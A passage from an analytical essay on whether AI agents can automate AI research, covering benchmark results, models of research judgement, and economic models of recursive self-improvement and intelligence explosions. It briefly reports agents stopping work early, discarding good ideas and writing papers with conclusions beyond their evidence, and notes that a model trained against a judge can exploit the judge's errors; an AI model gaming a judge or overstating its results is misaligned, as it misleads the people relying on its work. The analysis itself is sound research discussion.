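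### How larger budgets change the comparison with people

METR found the same crossover in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that 61 human experts also attempted. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. On the speedrun, the crossover for the two strongest models in 2026 came when spending reached what a person would be paid for 15 to 22 hours of work. This is not directly comparable with the RE-Bench result, because most of the agents' spending on the speedrun was for GPUs. METR expects that agents will eventually stay ahead at any budget.

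The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes tests of agents under different token limits. Success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the limit went from one million tokens to ten million. The newest models benefited most from higher limits. The extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work, and hardly at all where feedback was missing or came late.

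The institute also found that the number of tokens needed to complete a task grows as a power of the time the task takes a human expert. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. By these round figures, doubling the length of a task roughly triples the tokens. This growth is polynomial, and much slower than if the tokens tripled with every added hour. But completing a longer task is not the same as finding a better design, so the result is only indirect evidence about premise 3.

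METR's *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini kept improving GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations, along a power law for up to 300 attempts. It also reports that o3-mini made the kernels 1.81 times as fast on average. An agent can test a kernel quickly and measure exactly how fast it runs, so this task offers unusually good feedback.

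### Matching a method that people invented

Epoch AI tested whether agents could discover a new training method, which is harder than tuning an existing program. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave recent models a problem from a paper they had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of the method's gain, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

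This is a single method, and Epoch AI chose it from successful research. Many human projects on the same problem may have achieved nothing and gone unpublished, so 15% probably understates how well the agents compare with a typical human attempt. The figure still indicates how far the agents' best efforts fell short of an idea that people had found.

*PostTrainBench*, which tests more familiar work, also found a large gap. It gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a raw language model to do well on a particular test. The best agent reached 27.9%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers released. The developers were not limited to ten hours on one GPU, so the gap reflects resources as well as skill.

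Agents have beaten people on some problems with a clear numerical goal. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours to find a better mix of training data for a model that handles images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's researchers had used more than 200,000 GPU-hours to develop the earlier mix and compare it with others. But the agent could build on their findings, so its result depended on more computing than its own 11,000 GPU-hours.

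*AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* describes a larger win, on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable answers. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost $18,000. Human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning. The agents started from different ideas and shared their results on a forum, which may have kept them from all trying the same changes.

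A larger budget also doesn't help if the agent doesn't spend it. METR had to prompt its agents to continue because they often declared the work finished early. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* examines two projects, and in both the agents stopped before spending half of their budget for model use. Agents can also struggle to run the trials. In OpenAI's 2026 measurements, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one.

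## Judging designs before they are run

On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR's agents ran out of good ideas before they had spent their budget. A researcher who could tell which designs were promising without building them would need far fewer trials. Judging designs in advance is the strongest of the proposed ways around the objection because it reduces the number of trials rather than the cost of each.

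### What judgement does to the number of trials

Take again the design with six choices of ten options each, which takes a million trials on average to guess. Now suppose a researcher knows enough machine learning to get each choice right half the time. All six are then right once in 2⁶ trials, or 64. In general, with *k* independent choices and a probability *q* of getting each one right, the average number of trials is

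*N* = 1/*q*ᵏ.

| Choices that must all be right | Right 10% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 64 | 2 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 1 million | 8 |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 190 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10³⁰ | 38,000 |

Better judgement saves more trials on harder problems, where there are more choices to get right. Raising the chance of getting each choice right from 10% to 50% cuts the number of trials by a factor of about 16,000 with six choices and about 10¹⁴ with 20. The number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of choices, but the base falls from 10 to 2. At 90% the base is about 1.11, so 20 choices take about 8 trials and 100 choices take about 38,000.

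To stop the number of trials from growing exponentially, the researcher has to make fewer mistakes per choice as designs get more complicated. A researcher who is right 83% of the time needs about three trials for a design with six choices. To keep the number at about three, the researcher would have to be right 95% of the time with 20 choices and 99% of the time with 100. The error rate has to fall about as fast as the number of choices rises. This is hard because more ambitious designs usually involve less familiar choices.

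The exponential also disappears if the choices aren't independent and one principle settles many of them. With Chinchilla scaling, for example, a researcher can calculate how much data to use for a model of any size instead of guessing again for each one. If a researcher finds the right principle once in ten attempts, and it settles all six choices, the design takes ten trials instead of a million. Finding such a principle saves far more trials than guessing slightly better on each choice.

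Even with perfect judgement, a laboratory has to run at least one trial for each design it wants to confirm. At $13.5 million per full-size test, confirming ten improvements one at a time costs $135 million if all ten work. A researcher with very good judgement can save some of that by testing several changes together. If each change has a 90% chance of working, all the changes in a set of ten work about 35% of the time. Finding such a set therefore takes about three trials on average, compared with about 11 to find ten working changes one at a time. If each change has only a 50% chance of working, testing in sets of ten takes 1,024 trials on average, compared with 20 for testing changes one at a time.

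### Can reasoning replace experiments?

How fast any researcher learns depends on how many experiments they run (throughput), how much they learn from each (modelling efficiency), and how well they choose them (exploration quality). Higher throughput completes the *N* trials needed sooner, but doesn't reduce *N*. Improving modelling efficiency or exploration quality does, and research judgement is a large part of exploration quality.

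None of the three can entirely replace the others. Even a reasoner that was faster and more careful than any person, and had read everything ever published, would have to investigate if an answer depended on a fact nobody had recorded. Its intelligence would help it choose a more informative experiment and learn more from the result. On this view, exploration can become very efficient but remains necessary.

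Judgement also seems to come from experiments. People have no instinct for how a new material will behave or which change to a neural network will help until they have worked with such things. An expert who moves to another field usually has to spend time there before contributing. General habits carry over, such as keeping an open mind and planning experiments that could prove one wrong, but a sense of which results would be surprising is specific to a field. If this is right, an automated researcher can start with the judgement implicit in published papers, but needs trials of its own to develop judgement about designs that nobody has tried.

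Researchers might avoid running trials in three ways. One is direct construction, which means working out the answer from what is already known instead of testing candidates. This works for some AI research. If a new GPU kernel provably computes the same numbers as the old one, the laboratory doesn't need to train a model to check that it will be as good. It only has to time the kernel to see whether it is faster. But algebra can't show whether a new architecture will learn better from web text, because the answer depends on the text as well as the architecture.

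Simulation is another way to judge a design before running it. A laboratory could run all its experiments in a perfect simulation. In AI research, the obvious way to simulate a large training run is to do a small one, which is subject to the errors of any proxy test. Looking up results in a stored table, like the one Guo and colleagues used, is faster still, but someone has to do real runs first to fill the table. Simulation therefore reduces the resources needed for later trials, but its accuracy depends on earlier ones.

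Theory could save the most trials, since a correct theory can settle many choices at once. Philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, replies that such discoveries become knowledge only once an experiment confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Luuk is right that experiments are still needed, but the prediction spared physicists a blind search through possible particles. A theory that needs only a few trials to confirm it avoids the exponential growth in trials that makes blind search impractical.

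Luuk also gives the example of Archimedes, who was as brilliant as later mathematicians but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the knowledge it depended on. Luuk lists four missing prerequisites. Planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light required measurement, but algebraic notation and calculus did not. The example therefore shows that discoveries build on one another, but it doesn't show that each one requires an experiment.

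### Luuk's bound on what intelligence can save

Luuk also offers a mathematical limit on how much a better judge of hypotheses can speed up research. In the model, a researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* would bring progress. Intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the researcher picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that a trial brings progress is therefore

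*π*(*β*) = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

The speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of this chance for two researchers. As good hypotheses become very rare, *r* approaches zero and the ratio approaches *β*(high)/*β*(low). A researcher with *β* = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1, however hard the problem is. Luuk ran 3,000 simulations on artificial search problems, and the measured speed-ups stayed below this limit, ranging from 1.8 to 8.9 for these two researchers.

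The bound follows from the assumptions, but it depends almost entirely on one of them, that *β* stays the same however hard the problem is. The researcher with *β* = 0.1 picks the best hypothesis at least once in ten tries, whether good hypotheses make up half of the pool or a trillionth of it. Luuk's least intelligent searcher, called "random", has a *β* of 0.0009. Real and colleagues reported that good designs were as rare as one in 10¹² for some trivial tasks in AutoML-Zero. At that rarity, Luuk's "random" searcher would still find one in about 1,100 trials, while a truly blind search would take about a trillion.

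The ceiling disappears if *β*(low) is exactly zero. If one hypothesis in a million is good, a researcher with *β* = 0.9 is then 900,000 times as fast as blind search, and the advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer. The ceiling also disappears if judgement gets worse on harder problems, as in the example of independent choices. When six choices matter, the researcher who is right half the time is about 16,000 times as fast as the one who guesses. When 12 matter, that researcher is 244 million times as fast.

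The model therefore gives little support to the objection. Any researcher in the model with a fixed *β* above zero needs at most 1/*β* trials per step, so high intelligence has limited value only because even modest intelligence is assumed to have escaped the exponential already. Someone who accepts the model has to reject premise 3 for all such researchers.

Luuk also concludes that if progress requires a certain number of confirmed steps, and each confirmation takes a fixed time, no amount of intelligence can reduce the total time below the product of the two. In the model, a searcher that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100, although the slower problems were also somewhat more rugged. Two of the model's assumptions make this minimum look firmer than it is. Every step needs a separate test, although a good judge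 could combine several steps into one. The length of a test also never changes, although Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten later tests. Luuk is mainly concerned with invention in the physical world and accepts that purely digital research can go much faster. AI research is digital, but a training run still takes time, so some version of the minimum applies.

### Choosing which program to run

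Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much judging designs before running them saves in practice. Their research agent, AIRA-dojo, normally writes one change to the best program it has found, runs it and records the score. They had it write 15 candidate changes instead, which a language model compared two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The model could read each candidate's plan and code, along with earlier programs and their scores.

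The open model Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the candidates, without extra training. The team tested the agent on 20 machine-learning tasks from the AIRS-Bench benchmark, with ten attempts at each task and 24 hours on one GPU per attempt. A score of 0 matches the worst result by any agent, and 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose among the candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
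| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning about them | 0.711 |
| By reasoning after short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

No real agent could reach the ceiling in the last row on this budget, because the team counted only the winner's running time. Reasoning alone closed 42% of the gap between random choice and this ceiling, and pilot experiments closed 70%. The pilots lasted five minutes each and used up part of the 24 hours, so the agent with pilots started slowly but later overtook the others.

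With either kind of judge, the agent reached the unaided agent's final score in about 15 hours, roughly a third less time than without one. The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs. A run with a judge beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50%.

Even perfect selection at every step raised the score by only 0.064, because the judge can choose only from what the model proposes. Picking the best of 15 candidates replaces at most 15 trials at each step, so it cuts the total number of trials by a constant factor of at most 15. To reduce the number of trials further, the judge would have to sort through far more candidates, or the model would have to propose better ones.

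### How well language models predict results

Before these long runs, Foster and colleagues tested models as judges on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches on other tasks. The judge had to say which program in each pair had led to the better result, counting any later improvements to that program. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right between 65% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When another model read all three sets of reasons and made the final decision, accuracy rose to 69%. The team asked only for comparisons because models were unreliable when they had to forecast the score itself.

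Short pilot experiments helped much more than any amount of argument among the three models. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes for pilots, 83% with 30 minutes and 84% with four hours, so experiments revealed most of what they could about these programs in the first few minutes. This supports the view that exploration can't be skipped, but it also suggests that a small amount provides much of the benefit.

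These accuracies translate into the correlations used earlier for proxy tests. If true quality and the judge's estimate both follow bell curves with correlation *ρ*, the judge picks the better of two designs with probability

½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π.

A judge who is right two-thirds of the time therefore has a correlation of 0.5, about the level of the three models. An accuracy of 79% corresponds to a correlation of 0.78. The best of 15 designs is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 picks one about 0.9 above it on average. Running three designs and keeping the best would do as well. A judge with five-minute pilots does about as well as running seven designs and keeping the best. Adding candidates helps slowly, since choosing from 1,000 designs instead of 15 would raise the weaker judge's average pick only from 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations above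 the mean. The real correlations are probably somewhat lower, because Foster and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the hardest to judge.

Some pilots were also poor predictors. To fit a program into five minutes, the agent trained on less data, for fewer passes, or without combining several models. Most of these shortcuts did little harm. But predictions became much worse when the agent removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified how the program varied its training examples, since those details often made a design succeed.

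### Planning more and running less

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) moves effort from running experiments to planning them. One copy of GPT-5 writes research plans, and another carries them out. The plans form a tree, in which each new plan modifies an earlier one. The system chooses the next plan at random but favours branches that have done well. This preference grows stronger as the budget runs down, so the system explores widely at first and concentrates on its best branches near the end.

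The team compared PrimeScientist with autoresearch, which always builds on its current best program. Each system had 1.5 million tokens per task for planning, coding and analysis. On 12 tasks that required rediscovering known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 10% higher than autoresearch (0.774 vs. 0.702) with about half as many attempts (an average of 13 vs. 27).

A single task accounts for much of the difference in quality. Without it, the scores are 0.753 and 0.727. Each system searched only once per task. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison three times on six programming problems with a smaller model, both systems scored 0.436, and PrimeScientist used 24% fewer attempts. The findings in the 12 research tasks were already published, so some may have been in GPT-5's training data, which would make its plans look better than they would on a new question.

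A fixed token budget makes some reduction in attempts almost automatic, because tokens spent on planning are not available for attempts. The more useful result is that fewer attempts did not lead to worse designs, so extra planning is worthwhile for a laboratory whose trials cost far more than its planning. But the budget left out GPU time, so the experiment did not measure how much computation the better plans would save. It also found a saving of a quarter or a half at only one level of difficulty. That is not enough to tell whether judgement slows the exponential growth in attempts as problems get harder, or only reduces the number of attempts by a constant factor.

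### Learning taste from citations

Training judgement by reward normally takes many trials. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, avoided running any by using other scientists' citations. From 2.1 million papers, they assembled about 720,000 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A language model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked a paper, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for picking the more cited one.

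A model with 30 billion weights improved from 70% to 83% on pairs it had not seen, and from 72% to 83% on papers from 2025, which postdate the training data. Tong and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to fields left out of training, which is evidence against judgement being specific to one field. However, GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the first test without this training, so a large model may pick up much of this skill from the text it was trained on.

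This approach weakens premise 4 because the judge learns from trials that thousands of research groups have already run, so the laboratory doesn't have to run them itself. But it is unclear whether citations teach a model to recognise good designs. In one example, the trained judge correctly preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation methods would stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible guess about what other researchers will need, but it is little evidence of whether the algorithm works.

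Abstracts also usually report results, so the judge is given the outcome before it decides. An AI researcher has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, and models do poorly when the descriptions leave out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at ranking 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking only when the model was given complete introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the findings. These papers shared a topic and had all attracted some attention, so they were also harder to tell apart than Tong's pairs.

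Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each published paper, this model writes several follow-up ideas, the judge compares every pair, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Given a paper arguing that reinforcement learning can't take a language model far beyond its starting abilities, the trained model proposed a bonus for promising answers that differ from what the model usually produces. Other models judged the trained model's ideas to have more potential than those of the untrained one. But the team did not test the ideas by experiment, so the result shows only that training made them more appealing to judges. A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors, as with any proxy.

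### Two projects without a score to improve

In all these tests, the judge only had to compare candidates on a question someone else had defined. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more to decide. They took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own papers answering them. One question was about how language models take on different personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. For each project, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU time and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

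Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of poorly chosen data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence and unclear writing. But the agents handled the engineering well, and with almost no human help they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers said they resembled their own early approaches to the problem. But the agents tested them poorly. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tried them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the results were weak. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no good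 method existed. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Abandoning good ideas too early raises the number of trials, just as proposing bad ones does. If a weak test rejects four out of five good designs, the researcher must propose five times as many good designs, on average, before one survives. The loss is worse when the researcher starts with its best ideas, because each later idea is less promising. This problem did not arise for Foster and colleagues' judges, because their agent only had to pick one candidate to run.

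More money would not obviously have helped, since the agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent even though they could check the balance at any time. They also got plenty of criticism from a second copy of the model, which reviewed drafts in up to 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised many of the same problems as the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether this one was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

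To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the team repeated the tabular data project using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent found a more realistic dataset but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on going from one hypothesis to another, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

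The study covered only two projects. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches. They had worked on the questions for months and used far more GPU time than the agents. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. A software fault also reset the main agent's session 14 times in one project and five times in the other, erasing some of its working memory each time.

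The researchers who led the study are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. They published the reviews and most of the records. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says they hope to include people who disagree with them in the core team next time, and that they plan to test newer models. They could not use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

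It is also unclear how much a laboratory needs this kind of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended questions rather than from steadily improving a known score. A fairly weak judge combined with short pilots already saves trials when a score exists. But these agents saved no trials where researchers still have to decide what to measure and when a failure means that the idea is wrong, because they discarded ideas that the experts had thought worth pursuing.

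## Whether better designs pay for the next search

Under Premise 3, each step of improvement takes *r* times as many trials as the last. If a laboratory always worked at the same speed, its progress would soon almost stop. But the AI systems it builds can speed up its research, either by reducing the resources each trial needs or by choosing trials better. Progress slows only if the number of trials needed grows faster than the laboratory's capacity to run them.

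### Growth in trials and growth in research speed

Suppose that each generation of AI needs *g* times as many trials as the one before. (This is the earlier *r*, with one generation as the step.) Suppose also that each new generation makes research *s* times as productive per month. Cheaper trials and better judgement both count towards *s*. If a new design makes trials 1.4 times cheaper and its better judgement saves 30% of them, research becomes twice as productive, because 1.4/0.7 = 2. If the first generation takes *T*₁ months, generation *n* takes

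*T*ₙ = *T*₁ × (*g*/*s*)ⁿ⁻¹

months. Generations get shorter if *s* is greater than *g* and longer if it is smaller. The table follows three generations with *s* = 2, for a laboratory that starts with 100 trials a month.

| Generation | Trials per month | Trials needed (*g* = 1.5) | Months | Trials needed (*g* = 3) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 600 | 3 |
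| 3 | 400 | 450 | 1.1 | 1,800 | 4.5 |

Premise 3 is true in both cases, because the number of trials grows exponentially. Ten generations take about seven and a half months with *g* = 1.5 and 19 years with *g* = 3. With *g* = 1.5, any number of further generations would fit into the following two weeks. That is impossible, so *s* can't stay at 2 forever.

Even in the slower case, where feedback is too weak to make progress accelerate, it can save most of the search time. Without feedback (*s* = 1), ten generations with *g* = 3 would take about 4,900 years. With *s* = 2, the laboratory completes eight generations in the first ten years, and its research becomes 256 times as productive.

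### The same condition in published models

The idea is much older than language models. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what returns an AI gets on "cognitive reinvestment", or using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. In the notation above, the returns are high enough to accelerate improvement if *s* exceeds *g*. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If each generation multiplies optimisation power by *s* and recalcitrance by *g*, Bostrom's formula gives the same condition.

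Sebastian Benthall replied to Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that recalcitrance is likely to be high for prediction, an ability any powerful AI would need. He argues that a system can improve its predictions only so far by changing its own program, after which it needs more data or computing power. If so, *s* falls towards 1 when the easy changes run out. The argument is strongest for a system that only rewrites itself. An AI researcher that runs trials collects new data, but it needs computing power to do so.

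A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers a system whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows with time *T* only as *T* log *T*, barely faster than linearly. Each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much progress as the last (*g* = 2), while *s* gets ever closer to 1. According to the post, it is very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess.

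However, the apparent size of such returns depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic. If a program gains rating points at a steady rate, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The model of *s* and *g* partly avoids this problem because it measures improvement by its effect on research speed.

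Ord also describes a simple 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, in which AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This is the case *s* = 2 and *g* = 1, in which improvements never become harder to find. Ord notes that real chips have needed ever more labour and money for each doubling, so *g* should be greater than 1.

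Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, allows for this. Their toy model has AI systems that write research papers, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. The model gives the same times as the table, with papers in place of trials. For more realistic cases, Eth and Davidson use a single number, the returns to software research. It is the number of times that software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. (Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods and data.) In the long run, this number equals

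log *s* / log *g*,

which is greater than 1 exactly when *s* is greater than *g*. It is about 1.7 in the faster example and 0.63 in the slower one.

Suppose AI has taken over all the research and the first doubling takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold within a year. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

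### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought puts the median improvement at 28% a year and the growth in effort at about 7%, which gives returns of 4, though it warns that the assumptions are questionable. Forethought also reports Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4).

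Eth and Davidson settle on returns of about 1 to 4, partly because these figures leave out gains in what AI can do. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because all the evidence comes from years when researchers' computing power was growing. If each generation makes research twice as productive, *g* is 4 with returns of 0.5 and 1.4 with returns of 2, so the range includes both worked examples.

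Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the feedback into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of computation on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. The returns to efficiency and to capability must each exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

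Tadepalli estimates the growth in capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. With returns of 1.07, doubling cumulative research (*g* = 2) makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient (*s* = 2.1), so each generation is about 5% shorter than the last.

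A margin this narrow could easily be an error. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He says this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

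The efficiency estimate also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli measures it by the number of staff, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also count computation for experiments and assume effort triples each year. With that figure, Tadepalli's rate of efficiency progress would give returns of 0.84, and each generation would take longer than the last.

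### Faster thinking with the same hardware

Tadepalli's model counts the computation that runs the AI researchers but not the computation their experiments use. With fixed hardware, this omission can reverse the result. Suppose the first generation takes one month of thinking and coding and one month of experiments, and each new generation needs 1.5 times as much of both as the last. Each generation of AI thinks twice as fast as the one before, but experiments run at the same speed.

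The second generation then takes 0.75 months of thinking and 1.5 months of experiments, or 2.25 months in all. The third takes 0.56 months of thinking and 2.25 months of experiments, or 2.8 months. Generations get longer even though *s* exceeds *g* for the thinking. Experiments take up 80% of the third generation, so even instant thinking would shorten it by only a fifth.

More efficient training speeds up experiments. If each new design also halves the computation it takes to train a test model, the second generation takes 1.5 months and the third 1.1, as in the first table. But experiments speed up this much only if the test models stay the same size. A laboratory may use the more efficient method to train a more powerful product, and need more powerful test models too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms make the computation for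 products and for experiments go further by the same factor. The number of experiments a laboratory can run on models nearly as large as the product therefore stays the same.

In that paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu also try to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computation to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation. If *σ* is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research effort. The table shows how much effective research effort grows when only labour increases, using the paper's formula with equal weights on the two inputs.

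| Increase in research labour | Effort with *σ* = 2.58 | Effort with *σ* = 0.5 | Effort with *σ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | No change |
| 100 times | 35 times | 2.0 times | No change |
| 1,000 times | 330 times | 2.0 times | No change |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and used them to estimate *σ* in two ways. When they measured research computation by the number of operations, *σ* was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computation. When they counted experiments near the size of each company's largest models, *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

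The two answers differ because operations became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while large experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on computation. Given the falling price of operations, one would expect this if companies were replacing labour with computation. Given the rising price of large experiments, one would expect it if they couldn't replace those experiments with labour.

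Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the dispute. If the number of operations were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not change the result, but it changes it completely. The second estimate has a worse problem with its data, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation and assumed that it was always a third of training computation. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. In one check, calculating the price of computation differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line.

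The choice between them determines whether *s* can stay high. If *σ* is above 1, more AI labour keeps raising research speed, and progress still accelerates only if *s* exceeds *g*. If *σ* is below 1 and hardware is fixed, *s* eventually falls to 1 however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if *g* were below 1, meaning that each improvement was easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a human research team of constant size could then cause an intelligence explosion.

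### Ways around the shortage of experiments

Forethought suggests that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, analysing the results more thoroughly and stopping as soon as the answer is clear. They could also work on prompts and the software around a model, which need little computation to test, or rely on small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

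A fixed saving of this kind helps only once, because the next generation of AI starts with it and gains nothing further. Whitfill and Wu show that even a thousandfold saving leaves both *σ* and the condition for acceleration unchanged. To keep *s* high, each generation has to extrapolate better than the last.

Fixed hardware may also raise *g*. Forethought acknowledges that while hardware was growing, researchers could look for methods that work only at each new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at one scale. This is a serious concern because Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains depended on scale.

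Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what could happen. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computation available for training, and suppose that capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until the laboratory gets more computing power. Researchers could still find better designs, but these would no longer make research faster, and *s* would be 1.

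Even without a shortage of computation, *s* may fall because AI helps with only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each take half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes training overall 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a thousand times as efficient still makes training less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that end when the part AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck. Some parts can also be improved only so far. If a GPU program already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, its speed can at most double.

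### How short a generation can get

Each generation takes time as well as computing power. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. In his model, capability grows without limit by a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements don't level off. Both conditions hold in the example with *s* = 2 and *g* = 1.5, and the generation times add up to eight months.

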